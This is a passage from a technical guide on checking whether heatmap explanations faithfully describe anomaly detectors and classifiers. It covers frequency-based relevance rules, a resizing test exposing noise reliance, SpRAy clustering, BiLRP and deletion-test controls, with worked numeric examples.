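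They demonstrated it on a network that identifies a speaker's sex from the raw sound wave. A heatmap over time spread the relevance fairly evenly across the loud parts of the recording, which didn't explain the network's decision. A heatmap over frequencies placed the relevance on a tone between 180 and 200 hertz and its multiples, which is typical of female voices. The total relevance is the same in both heatmaps. To show frequencies over time, the software cuts the recording into short windows. The relevance in each window then matches that of the same stretch of the recording only if the windows have hard edges and don't overlap.

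Other attribution methods can also use a virtual inspection layer. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) shows that computing integrated gradients over frequencies is equivalent to adding such a layer to ordinary integrated gradients. If the detector's internals are inaccessible, FreqRISE can be used because it is model-agnostic, but *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) reports that FreqRISE needs many samples and often produces noisy maps.

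### The pixel-frequency rule

The rule for sound waves needs a change before it works on a distance-based detector. It divides each input's relevance by the input's value. This is safe with most LRP rules because they give no relevance to an input of zero, but in a distance-based detector such an input often has relevance. For example, a black pixel, with the value 0, may be the most relevant pixel in a picture if it is always white in normal pictures. Kauffmann and colleagues avoid the division by transforming the difference between the input and each normal example.

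Write $v_k$ for the $k$-th wave pattern, scaled to length 1, and $v_{ki}$ for its value at pixel $i$. The amount of pattern $k$ in the difference between the input $x$ and normal example $x_j$ is

$$c_{jk} = \sum_i v_{ki}\,(x_i - x_{ij})$$

Each normal example already has a share $R_j$ of the score from the softmin rule. The relevance of pixel $i$ at frequency $k$ is then

$$R_{ik} = \sum_j \frac{(x_i - x_{ij})\;v_{ki}\;c_{jk}}{\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2}\;R_j$$

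In practice, one adds a tiny constant to the denominator in case the input coincides with a normal example. Summing over all frequencies gives the ordinary pixel heatmap, because the patterns sum to the difference at each pixel. Summing over all pixels gives each frequency a relevance proportional to $c_{jk}^2$.

A picture of two pixels has only two patterns. The low-frequency pattern is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, in which both pixels change together, and the high-frequency pattern is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, in which they change in opposite directions. With a single normal example and a score equal to the squared distance, the rule gives:

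| Difference from the normal example | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Low frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (3, 1) | 9 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

The first two pictures have identical pixel heatmaps. But the first is brighter all over, as under a stronger lamp, while the second has pixels that differ from one another, as with noise.

In the third picture, pixel 1 gets 6 from the low frequency and 3 from the high one, while pixel 2 gets 2 and −1. The low-frequency pattern alone would make both pixels differ by 2, and the high-frequency pattern corrects these differences to 3 and 1. The −1 reflects the resulting drop in pixel 2's share and doesn't mean that pixel 2 is normal. An auditor who deletes negative values before adding the contributions, as many heatmap programs do, would get the wrong totals.

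The rule works only for squared distances. If the detector adds up absolute differences instead, the picture with the difference $(1,1)$ scores 2, but the amounts of its two frequency patterns are 1.41 and 0, which don't add up to 2.

### From an explanation to a test

In the frequency heatmaps, most of the background relevance was at high frequencies, while the real defects appeared mostly in the middle range. At high frequencies, D2Neighbors responded to the bottle's border, the printing on the capsule, specks on the pill, the wood's stripes and the individual bristles of the toothbrush.

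Charts of relevance by frequency are easy to misread because the bands contain different numbers of patterns. In this study, the lowest band contains 3 of the 50,176 patterns and the highest about 8,200. Pure random noise spreads evenly over all the patterns, so the highest band would contain 16% of it and the lowest almost none. To see whether a detector is especially sensitive to fine detail, an auditor should divide each band's relevance by its number of patterns. The undivided total still shows how much of the score would be lost without the fine detail.

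This gave the researchers a prediction they could test without masks. If part of the score comes from high-frequency noise, removing the noise should lower the score, even for defective products. They removed it by changing how the photographs were shrunk. The original method was nearest-neighbour resizing. When a photograph shrinks from 1,000 pixels across to 224, each new pixel replaces about 20 old ones, and nearest-neighbour resizing copies one of them and ignores the rest, which turns fine texture into speckle. The replacement method smooths the picture as it shrinks it, which is called antialiasing and is usually considered an improvement.

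The researchers left the trained detectors unchanged and applied the smoother method only to the test photographs, as might happen if a factory updated its image software. D2Neighbors' average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and its share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

### Why cleaner photographs hid the defects

The squared distance between two pictures includes the noise in both. If the noise in the input and the noise in a stored example are independent, their contributions add up on average. Suppose each contributes 40 to the squared distance between two planks, a defect contributes another 20, and the threshold is 90.

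| Plank | Noise in stored example | Noise in input | Defect | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, rough resizing | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 | no |
| Defective, rough resizing | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 | yes |
| Sound, smooth resizing | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | no |
| Defective, smooth resizing | 40 | 0 | 20 | 60 | no |

Without the noise in the input, every score drops by 40 and the defective plank passes. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from BIFOLD, the researchers' institute in Berlin, warns that a drop in noise can make every input look normal in this way. The failure is hard to notice in use because the detector stays silent instead of raising false alarms.

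The same example shows a weakness in the evidence, because a fall in F1 can mean either that the detector can no longer tell defective products from sound ones or only that the scores have shifted. The defective plank scores 20 more than the sound one under both methods, so the AUC hasn't changed, and lowering the threshold to 50 would restore the detector completely. An auditor who repeats the test should calculate the AUC as well. If it is unchanged, the factory needs a new threshold, but a fall means that the ranking itself depended on the noise. A factory without any labelled defects can at least track the average score of its ordinary output, which in the example drops from 80 to 40 on the day of the update.

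A heatmap can also mislead because an attribution divides the whole score, including the part that every input shares. Under rough resizing, 80% of the defective plank's score comes from noise, so its heatmap would make it seem that the detector relies mostly on noise. But the sound plank has the same noise, and the defect alone accounts for the difference between their scores.

### Other distances, and PatchCore

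Kauffmann and colleagues also tried versions of D2Neighbors that raise each pixel's absolute difference to the power 1 or 4 instead of squaring it. The power determines how much faint, widespread noise counts against a strong local defect. Take a defect that changes 10 pixels by 1, and noise that changes 10,000 pixels by 0.05:

| Power | Contribution of the defect | Contribution of the noise | Defect's share |
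|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| 2 | 10 | 25 | 29% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.06 | 99% |

The researchers expected the higher powers to withstand the change of resizing better, and on average they did. These are the F1 scores before and after the change:

| Category | Power 1 | Power 2 | Power 4 | PatchCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.92 → 0.83 | 0.92 → 0.91 |
| Capsule | 0.91 → 0.45 | 0.91 → 0.73 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.88 |
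| Pill | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.92 → 0.88 |
| Toothbrush | 0.97 → 0.87 | 0.93 → 0.85 | 0.90 → 0.75 | 0.89 → 0.64 |
| Wood | 0.93 → 0.71 | 0.93 → 0.67 | 0.93 → 0.78 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| Average | 0.93 → 0.74 | 0.92 → 0.80 | 0.91 → 0.83 | 0.92 → 0.85 |

Capsules fit the explanation best because their defects are small and they lie on a rough surface that fills the whole picture with fine noise. But power 4 fell least of the three only for capsules and wood, and it fell most for bottles and toothbrushes. The averages support the explanation, though much of that support comes from one category.

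A high power also has a drawback that this test doesn't measure. A pale stain that changes 1,000 pixels by 0.1 adds 10 to a squared distance but only 0.1 when the power is 4. A speck of dust that changes one pixel by 1 adds 1 in both cases, so it outweighs the stain when the power is 4.

PatchCore needs a different explanation. It scores the worst patch instead of adding up the whole picture, so noise can't accumulate across the background, and on wood it barely changed. Its large drop came on toothbrushes, where some defects are thin, bent bristles. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that smoothing weakened these bristles until PatchCore's pretrained network no longer picked them up. If that is right, the detector was looking at the right thing and the new resizing removed part of the evidence, which is not a Clever Hans effect. (PatchCore's scores were already lower than in its original publication.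 The researchers attribute most of that gap to resizing too.)

The resizing test works only if the defects stay visible after resizing. *Towards High-Resolution Industrial Image Anomaly Detection* (2025) recommends choosing the resolution according to the size of the anomalies, so that small ones are not lost when the image is shrunk. Before blaming a detector, an auditor should check that a person can still see the defects in the resized photographs.

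### Averages, and normal examples with high scores

One heatmap could be a fluke, and nobody can study thousands of them closely. The simplest summary is an average. Kauffmann and colleagues averaged the frequency attributions over all defective test pictures in a category, which works because a frequency means the same thing in every picture. Averaging pixel heatmaps works only if the pictures line up, as they do for bottles photographed from directly above. If screws lie at different angles, the average is a blur.

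Each heatmap should be divided by its own total relevance before averaging, so that every picture has equal weight. Without this step, if 90 planks score 10 and 10 planks score 200, the 10 high scorers supply 2,000 of the total relevance of 2,900, or 69%, and the average mostly describes them. Dividing reduces their share to 10%. Even then, an average hides rare faults. If 5 heatmaps in 100 rest entirely on a watermark, the watermark gets 5% of the average relevance and is easy to overlook.

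An auditor who has no defect masks, or even no defects, usually still has plenty of normal images whose scores can be explained. The auditor sets aside some that the detector hasn't stored or trained on, ranks them by score, and makes heatmaps for the highest. The images must be new to the detector because a stored image is at distance zero from itself. The heatmaps presumably highlight harmless variations that could cause false alarms, such as a reflection or a slightly rotated part, but they may also reveal a real defect that was included in the normal set by mistake.

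Comparing these heatmaps with those of real alarms also corrects for the noise they share. In the plank example, high frequencies contribute 80 points to the scores of both the defect-free plank and the defective one. Subtracting the defect-free average from the defective average leaves the 20 points that distinguish the defective plank.

Explanations of normal examples can't reveal every wrong feature. For example, none of the normal test photographs of the metal lids contained the glare, so explanations of them would not have highlighted it.

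### Grouping heatmaps with SpRAy

To find faults that affect only some pictures, an auditor can sort the heatmaps into groups and look at a few from each. Lapuschkin and colleagues designed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) for this. It has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small, uniform size, which speeds up the rest and makes the statistics more reliable.
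3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering.
4. Decide from the result how many distinct groups there are, and inspect them.

Spectral clustering links similar heatmaps, with stronger links for closer matches, then calculates the eigenvalues of a matrix built from those links. In the usual construction, the number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. Suppose there are six heatmaps, three that highlight a scratch and three that highlight a corner. If each group has links of strength 1 among its members and none to the other group, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one weak link of strength 0.1 between the groups changes them to 0, 0.06, 3, 3, 3 and 3.14. The second value is no longer zero, but the jump from 0.06 to 3 still indicates two groups. The auditor can use this jump, called the "eigengap", to choose the number of groups instead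 of guessing it in advance.

SpRAy found four groups in the horse photographs that misled the Fisher vector classifier. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the source tag in the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones. The tag probably produced two groups because reshaping the heatmaps to a common format puts it in different places. SpRAy also found that the neural network relied on padding around aeroplane photographs, which the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, so the group reflected a feature the network used.

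SpRAy's main limitation is that it depends on where a fault appears in the image. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, explain that grouping input heatmaps only finds well-localised faults that turn up in similar places. They tested this on a network that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. SpRAy grouped the pictures with a black circular border from the microscope, which always has the same shape and position. Pictures with rulers, which can lie anywhere, ended up scattered among the rest.

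The rulers did form a group when the researchers instead clustered the relevance of the network's internal features. They took the relevance scores from a late layer and kept only each feature's highest score, wherever in the picture it occurred. A feature that responds to rulers therefore gets a similar score whether the ruler is at the top or the bottom.

Whichever version an auditor uses, a strange group isn't necessarily a fault. It may reflect a valid strategy that the model rarely uses, so a subject expert has to check it. Common faults can also look ordinary. When Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to some medical images and a burst of noise to some heart recordings, these dominant cues did not always stand out as outliers. An auditor should therefore inspect the large, ordinary groups as well as the small, odd ones.

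All of these tests involve classifiers or game-playing programs, and anomaly detectors raise other problems. The noise that affected D2Neighbors covers the whole picture, so the pixel heatmaps have no shared location to group them by. Grouping the frequency profiles may work better, because they depend much less on position. Pahde and colleagues analysed one class at a time so that the groups wouldn't just reproduce the classes, and an auditor should analyse each product separately for the same reason. A dozen alarms don't provide enough heatmaps to group, but explaining the detector's scores for normal pictures might.

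*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three free programs that cover the whole process. Zennit computes the heatmaps, CoRelAy groups them, and ViRelAy displays pictures, heatmaps and groups side by side in a web browser.

### When the features come from another network

PatchCore and many one-class detectors compare features from a pretrained network. If that network responds strongly to something irrelevant, every detector built on it may too. A frequency analysis of the pixels won't necessarily reveal this, so the auditor needs to know why the network treats two images as similar.

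Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed a method called BiLRP to answer this. They measure similarity by the dot product, which multiplies the two pictures' features one by one and adds up the results:

$$y(x,x') = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$$

where $\phi_m(x)$ is the $m$-th of $h$ features that the network computes for picture $x$. An ordinary heatmap can't explain this number, because a label in one picture makes the pictures similar only if the other picture has a matching label. BiLRP therefore gives relevance to *pairs* of pixels, one from each picture. It runs ordinary LRP for each feature in each picture and multiplies the results:

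$$R_{ii'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_i\bigl(\phi_m(x)\bigr)\;R_{i'}\bigl(\phi_m(x')\bigr)$$

Here $R_i(\phi_m(x))$ is the relevance of pixel $i$ for feature $m$. For ReLU networks without constant terms, the relevance scores of the pixel pairs add up exactly to the similarity. A network with 1,000 features requires 2,000 backward passes, and two pictures of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs. Auditors therefore combine pixels into patches and draw lines only between the pairs of patches that matter most.

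Kauffmann and colleagues used chest X-rays to test PubMedCLIP, a version of the image network CLIP adapted to captioned medical images, with BiLRP. PubMedCLIP supplies features in the same way as the network inside PatchCore, though it isn't an anomaly detector itself. For pairs of patients with COVID-19, the lines mostly connected printed text and similar markings on the two scans, not the lungs. The network correctly rated the scans as similar, but for a reason unrelated to the disease.

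The researchers built a classifier on these features, using 2,597 scans without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 535 scans, with and without the disease, that volunteers had gathered from many places and posted on GitHub. Its accuracy, averaged over the two diagnoses, was 88.6%. It got every NIH scan right but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the healthy GitHub scans. That figure is based on only 25 scans, or about 10 mistakes. Heatmaps averaged over the NIH scans showed that markings in the upper right corner counted as evidence against COVID-19. The healthy GitHub scans had different markings, which may explain the mistakes.

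Anyone could have found the 40% error rate without BiLRP by separating the results by source, but that would have required knowing the sources and having disease labels, neither of which BiLRP required.

An experiment with truck pictures provides the best evidence that such explanations reflect what the network uses. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a printed logo in the lower left corner, while two other networks, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, matched the trucks themselves. The researchers then pasted a similar logo onto every truck picture. The accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and trucks misclassified as garbage trucks now made up 55% of its errors. The classifiers built on the other two networks lost at most 0.3 percentage points of accuracy.

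These results don't carry over directly to a detector that measures distance. The squared distance between two pictures combines three dot products:

$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert^2 = y(x,x) + y(x',x') - 2\,y(x,x')$$

Suppose a network describes each scan with two features, the first for text and the second for the lungs. Scan A has the values $(3,2)$ and normal scan B has $(3,1)$. Their similarity is $9+2=11$, mostly because of the text. Their squared distance is $0+1=1$, all of it from the lungs, because their text values are equal. Scan C has the same lungs as B but no text, so its values are $(0,1)$ and its squared distance from B is 9. A detector that scores scans by their distance from B would therefore give the healthy scan C a far higher anomaly score than scan A, whose lungs differ from B's.

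Text on the scans can therefore harm a distance-based detector only if it varies between scans, in which case it can obscure the disease. If BiLRP shows that a network relies on text, the auditor should next look at inputs whose text differs from the normal examples. To trace a score, the auditor can apply BiLRP to all three terms of the formula. Each explanation covers only one pair of pictures, so it makes sense to begin with a missed defect and its nearest normal example.

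## Checking that the explanation describes the detector

When a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a picture, the detector may be responding to the wrong feature, or the heatmap may not accurately show what the detector responds to. Repairing the detector helps only in the first case.

To check that an explanation describes the detector, the auditor has to change the input or the detector and see what happens. Comparing the explanation with one from a second method can't settle the question, whether or not the two agree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

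### The deletion test

The deletion test replaces the highlighted region with normal content and measures how far the anomaly score falls. Replacing any part of a photograph may change the score a little, so the auditor also replaces other regions of the same size: several chosen at random, one at the centre and one along the strongest edges. The random regions show the effect of an arbitrary change. The centre is a good guess when the product sits in the middle of the photograph, and a heatmap that merely outlined objects would mark the edges. The auditor can choose all of these regions without using the detector, so the heatmap is evidence about the detector only if replacing its highlighted region lowers the score more than replacing the others does.

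In an example with invented numbers, a photograph of a scratched metal lid with glare in one corner scores 50, while undamaged lids score about 12. The heatmap highlights the glare. Each replaced region is a square covering 4% of the photograph, filled from a photograph of an undamaged lid in the same position. The table gives the score after replacement for two possible detectors.

| Region replaced | Detector that responds to glare | Detector that responds to scratches |
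|---|---|---|
| Highlighted corner | 15 | 48 |
| Random squares (average of 19) | 47 | 46 |
| Centre | 48 | 47 |
| Strongest edges | 46 | 47 |
| The scratch | 49 | 16 |

If the detector responds to glare, replacing the highlighted corner lowers the score by 35, compared with 3 for a random square, so the heatmap is right and the detector is using the wrong feature. If the detector responds to scratches, replacing the corner lowers the score no more than replacing a random square does, so the heatmap is wrong. Replacing the scratch then confirms that the detector responds to it, as it should.

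The 19 random squares also provide a rough check on whether chance could explain the result. If the heatmap were no better than chance, the highlighted square would produce the largest fall of all 20 only one time in 20. The random regions should have the same shape as the highlighted one, because a solid square and a thousand scattered pixels can cover the same area but disturb a picture very differently.

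A small fall doesn't always mean that the region is unimportant. With PatchCore, for example, replacing the worst patch lowers the score only to the distance of the second worst. To allow for this, researchers usually remove more and more of the picture in the order the heatmap ranks it, and average the results. Write $x_k^{\text{map}}$ for the picture after $k$ removals in the heatmap's order and $x_k^{\text{rand}}$ for the picture after $k$ removals in random order. The heatmap's advantage over $K$ steps is

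$$\text{advantage} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(o(x_k^{\text{rand}})-o(x_k^{\text{map}})\Bigr)$$

Suppose removing 4%, 8% and 12% of the lid leaves scores of 15, 14 and 14 when the removal follows the heatmap's order, and 47, 44 and 41 when the order is random. The differences are 32, 30 and 27, and the advantage is their average, 29.7. A useless heatmap would have an advantage of about zero.

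### What to put in the gap

An unnatural filling, such as a grey square on a photograph, can itself raise an anomaly score, as the averages that Antwarg and colleagues substituted did. Here are invented scores for two detectors that both respond to the scratch and nothing else:

| Change to the scratched lid | Detector that adds up all pixels | Detector that uses the worst patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
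| Sound metal over the scratch | 16 | 16 |
| Sound metal over a random area | 50 | 50 |
| Grey square over the scratch | 61 | 70 |
| Grey square over a random area | 95 | 70 |

The test works for both detectors when sound metal replaces the scratch. When the grey square replaces it, both scores rise, which would suggest that the scratch never mattered. The random control corrects this for the detector that adds up all pixels, because the square adds 45 wherever it lies and the difference between the scratch and the random area is still 34. The control doesn't help with the detector that uses the worst patch, because the grey square is the worst patch in both places and the scores are identical.

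In *Back to the Baseline* (manuscript dated June 2024, appeared December 2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues applied more than 15 attribution methods to an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They ran deletion tests with fillings such as random noise, a single colour, shuffled pixels and a local average. The ranking of the methods changed with the filling, so someone could choose a filling that favoured a particular method.

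The problem occurs even in linear models. For example, suppose a model adds the first feature to three times the second, and the input is $(5, 1)$. Setting each feature to zero in turn changes the output by 5 and 3, so the first feature looks more important. Adding 0.5 to each in turn changes the output by 0.5 and 1.5, so the second looks more important. More generally, Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, integrated gradients and several related methods get the best possible result when the filling is zero, while plain saliency maps and SmoothGrad are best when the filling adds uniform noise.

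They argue that a good filling should remove the information in a region without making the picture unlike the training data. None of the existing fillings they tested did both well, and those that removed more information also made the pictures more unusual. They measured unusualness by the distance from the altered picture to its nearest training picture in the network's features, which is how many distance-based detectors compute an anomaly score. The study didn't include any anomaly detectors, but its result suggests that the fillings that remove the most information would be the most likely to raise anomaly scores.

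The same difficulty affects the insertion test, which starts with a picture made entirely of filling and restores the most important pixels first. About 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from pictures close to it. Deletion is therefore the better test for auditing an anomaly detector, even though insertion gave a more stable ranking of methods.

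Software that paints in a plausible background can fail for a different reason. Picard and colleagues use the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. If the heatmap correctly highlights the snow, the software fills the gap with more snow to match the surroundings. The classifier's output then hardly changes, so the correct heatmap fails the test. Similarly, if the rim of a glare is still visible, the software may paint the glare back in.

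Their own solution is to fill with a picture computed to make the network's last layer of features zero. This gave a better compromise for classifiers. A deep one-class detector whose centre is at zero would give the whole picture a score of zero, but pasting a piece of it into a photograph might still raise the anomaly score.

For products that always appear in the same position, the simplest filling is the matching area of a sound product. The auditor can check any filling by first pasting it into photographs of sound products, where it should barely change the score. If a sound lid scores 12 unaltered, about 13 with a patch from another sound lid, and 57 with a grey square, only the patch is suitable.

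### Randomising the weights

Some explanation methods produce much the same heatmap whatever the detector has learned. For example, a method that traces edges can produce a convincing heatmap of a scratch without using the detector at all. The weight-randomisation check is designed to catch such methods. The auditor replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, a few layers at a time, recomputes the heatmap, and compares it with the original, for instance by calculating the rank correlation between their pixel values. If the heatmap barely changes, it depends little on what the network learned.

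Picard and colleagues trace this check to research from 2018, which also compared heatmaps from a model trained on the true labels with those from a model trained on random labels. A detector trained only on normal examples has no labels to shuffle, so the auditor has to change its weights. KDE has no trained weights, but the auditor can swap its stored examples for those of another product. For PatchCore or a deep one-class model, the auditor must also use the randomised network to recompute the stored patches or the centre, because distances from the old ones would be meaningless.

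Passing the weight-randomisation check shows only that the heatmap depends on the trained weights. Suppose a programming error reverses a heatmap, so it highlights the pixels that matter least. Randomising the weights changes the reversed heatmap just as much as the correct one, so the reversed heatmap also passes.

A heatmap can also fail the check while describing the detector accurately. If an untrained autoencoder outputs a nearly black picture, the residual is almost the input itself, and a trained autoencoder whose residual heatmap looks much the same would fail. But the squared residuals add up exactly to the score, so it is more likely that the detector mostly measures brightness, as many of the brain-scan detectors did, than that the heatmap misrepresents it.

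### Silencing parts of a machine's sound

*A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (Buck, Cosma and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the deletion test to recordings of 14 types of machine, including fans, gearboxes and toy trains. The detector turns each recording into a spectrogram, computes features from it with a neural network, and measures how far those features are from the features of normal recordings.

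The researchers divided the spectrogram into five frequency bands, each 1,600 hertz wide, and set one band at a time to zero. They recorded how much the anomaly score changed and compared this with the average relevance that each explanation method gave the band. They measured the agreement by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other. (Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five lowers it from 1 to 0.9.)

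| Method | Overall correlation | Lowest for any machine | Highest for any machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.54 | −0.25 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.75 |

Occlusion covers one small patch of the input at a time and records how the output changes. This is nearly the same operation as the test, and Buck and colleagues acknowledge that it gives occlusion an advantage. The results for Grad-CAM are more informative because they vary so much. Its heatmaps ranked the bands well for a toy car but partly backwards for a toy train, so a good result on one machine doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

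The results are also hard to interpret because the test uses the size of the change in score and ignores its direction. It records a change of 10 whether removing a band lowers the score from 30 to 20 or raises it from 30 to 40. But the drop probably means the band contained part of the anomaly, while the rise may mean the detector is reacting to the empty band, which presumably never occurs in a normal recording.

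The paper also describes the procedure inconsistently. In one place the researchers retrain the detector without the band, and in another they only alter the input. Retraining produces a different detector, whose scores can't confirm an explanation of the original.

The study also lacks a simple control: a "heatmap" that just copies the loudness of each band. The researchers note that the heatmaps concentrated on low and middle frequencies, which are usually the loudest. Removing the lowest band also did the most damage to detection on the development machines, where the average AUC fell from 73.5% to 63.0%. A loudness map might therefore have correlated quite well with the changes in score. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 0.53 for integrated gradients reflects information about the detector.

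### Heatmaps that have to beat a blob in the middle

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) required such comparisons in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*. Their detector is a classifier trained on both genuine photographs from online product reviews and AI-generated ones, not an anomaly detector. Their results for particular methods may therefore not apply to anomaly detection, but the design of their test does.

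They compared fifteen attribution methods with three controls that never use the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre, and the picture's edges. For each map, they blurred the highest-ranked regions first and measured the average fall in the detector's output, relative to the effect of blurring everything. A method passed only if the 95% confidence interval for its advantage over the random map was entirely above zero. They ran this test on 200 photographs in which software had edited one area and on 60 entirely AI-generated images.

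| Map | Advantage, edited photographs | Advantage, generated photographs | Match with the edited area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 | 0.360 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 | 0.180 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | −0.042 | 0.112 |
| Centre control | 0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Edge control | 0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 |

Twelve of the fifteen methods passed on the edited photographs, and eight passed on the generated ones. Grad-CAM and two closely related methods failed on both sets, as did the centre and edge controls.

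The last column gives the average precision of each map against a mask of the area the software was asked to edit. On this measure, the centre blob beat every method in the table, and the best of all fifteen methods only matched it, at 0.466. Most edits were near the middle of the picture, so a map could match the mask well without containing information about the detector. The same could happen with defect masks if the defects are usually in the middle of the product. Agreement with a mask therefore can't replace the deletion test.

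Attention rollout combines the attention weights inside the network's pretrained part, which show how strongly each patch draws on the others. It never uses the part that the researchers trained to recognise AI images, so randomising that part would leave the heatmap unchanged and the method would fail the check. Yet it came third in the deletion test on both sets of pictures. A heatmap can therefore point to regions that matter to the detector without depending on what the detector learned. An auditor who used attention rollout to compare two detectors built on the same pretrained network would get identical heatmaps.

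Kuturin and colleagues planned their own randomisation check, using heatmaps from a model trained on shuffled labels, but the check couldn't test the gradient methods. They warn that a missing result doesn't count as a pass.

Whether any method passes also depends on the detector. An earlier version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as genuine, and none of the methods beat the random map on those photographs. The heatmaps had almost nothing to explain, as with anomalies that leave no residual. An auditor should therefore run the deletion test on defects that clearly raised the score.

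The filling remains a weak point. The main comparison used only blur, which the occlusion method also uses to make its heatmaps. On the earlier detector, the researchers also tried filling with an average colour. The average advantage of one of their own methods changed from −0.755 to 2.359, but both confidence intervals included zero, and a few pictures dominated the second average. The data were therefore too noisy to show whether the method beat chance or which filling suited it better. The researchers couldn't use AI to paint in the gaps because the painted area would contain the traces that the detector looks for. An unnatural filling causes a similar problem for an anomaly detector.

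The confidence intervals also depend on what counts as one observation. The full set of 368 edited photographs came from only 217 scenes. Counting each scene, rather than each edited photograph, as one observation widened the intervals by 5% to 64%. A factory that photographs every defective part from five angles should likewise count each part as one observation.

Changing the file format exposed the detector's worst fault without a heatmap. The genuine photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEG files. The strongest model scored 0.9999 out of 1 on the original test set, but only 0.7254 after the researchers converted the generated pictures to WebP. The fault would have been hard to see in a heatmap because compression affects the whole picture.

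### Removing events from a video

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, tested detectors by removing events instead of pixels. In their main experiments, they audited six detectors on UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos. The detectors were trained on both normal videos and videos of crimes and accidents, with labels for whether each video contains an anomaly but not when it occurs.

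The detectors read features that the CLIP network computes from a video, so the researchers altered those features and left the detectors unchanged. A vision-language model first described the training videos as chains of agents, actions and outcomes, such as a truck that collides and then stops. A second model learned to predict these chains from the features. A third, a diffusion model, added noise to the features and then removed it, using the chains as guidance. Leaving a chain out of the guidance produces features with less trace of the event that the chain describes.

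The researchers then compared the detector's AUC on features regenerated with all the chains and with some of them missing. Using regenerated features in both cases matters because regeneration alone could disturb the detector, though here it lowered AUC by at most 0.3 percentage points.

As a control, the researchers removed the same number of items from the description at random. The table gives the fall in AUC in percentage points. Its last two columns come from a different generator, which they trained to make the features diverge when an event is missing.

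| Detector | Events removed | Random items removed | Events removed, divergent generator | Random items removed, divergent generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGFN | 6.78 | −1.45 | 8.76 | 17.95 |
| UR-DMU | 5.21 | −0.68 | −2.10 | 9.88 |
| RTFM | 6.77 | 0.86 | −0.46 | 42.48 |
| DSANet | 4.23 | −1.22 | 42.81 | 13.53 |
| VadCLIP | 6.47 | 1.13 | 32.75 | 12.58 |
| GlanceVAD | 5.09 | 0.37 | 9.31 | 9.56 |

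With the ordinary generator, removing the events hurt all six detectors more than the random removal did, and every 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The random removal typically moved the features at least as far, so the size of the change doesn't explain the result.

The divergent generator shows how misleading a test can be without this control. DSANet lost 42.81 points when the events were removed, which on its own looks like strong evidence that it relies on them. But RTFM lost 42.48 points under random removals, while its AUC improved slightly when the events were removed. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev conclude that the generator produced features unlike any real video and that the detectors reacted to those features. Of the three studies, this one comes closest to showing how an unnatural filling affects an anomaly detector, although it reports worse rankings,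 not higher anomaly scores.

Even in the ordinary version, the model that encodes the chains had to be specially trained to give a very different code when events are missing. Without that training, removing events had the same small effect as removing random items. The audit therefore measures how the detectors respond to one carefully constructed change, and a detector might respond weakly because the change itself was weak.

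The method also can't measure whether a detector relies on the background. Removing background items barely changed the AUC, but the researchers had trained the encoding to ignore such removals, so they say the result reflects the training and not the detectors. This is a serious gap because earlier research they cite found that video detectors do use the background as a cue. They add that their results describe a detector's behaviour over a whole dataset, not its reason for flagging a particular video. Because the method removes ordinary events along with unusual ones, a fall in AUC doesn't prove that the detector relied on the crime.

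The same kind of test can show that a written explanation doesn't describe the detector. Holmes-VAU, a vision-language model, gives a video an anomaly score and describes what is wrong. The researchers asked it about three videos again, telling it to leave out some element of the scene. The scores barely changed, whether or not the description did. If the description can change while the score stays nearly the same, it doesn't explain how the model reached the score.

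### The order of the checks

The cheapest checks come first, since they can rule out a heatmap before the auditor spends time on the others.

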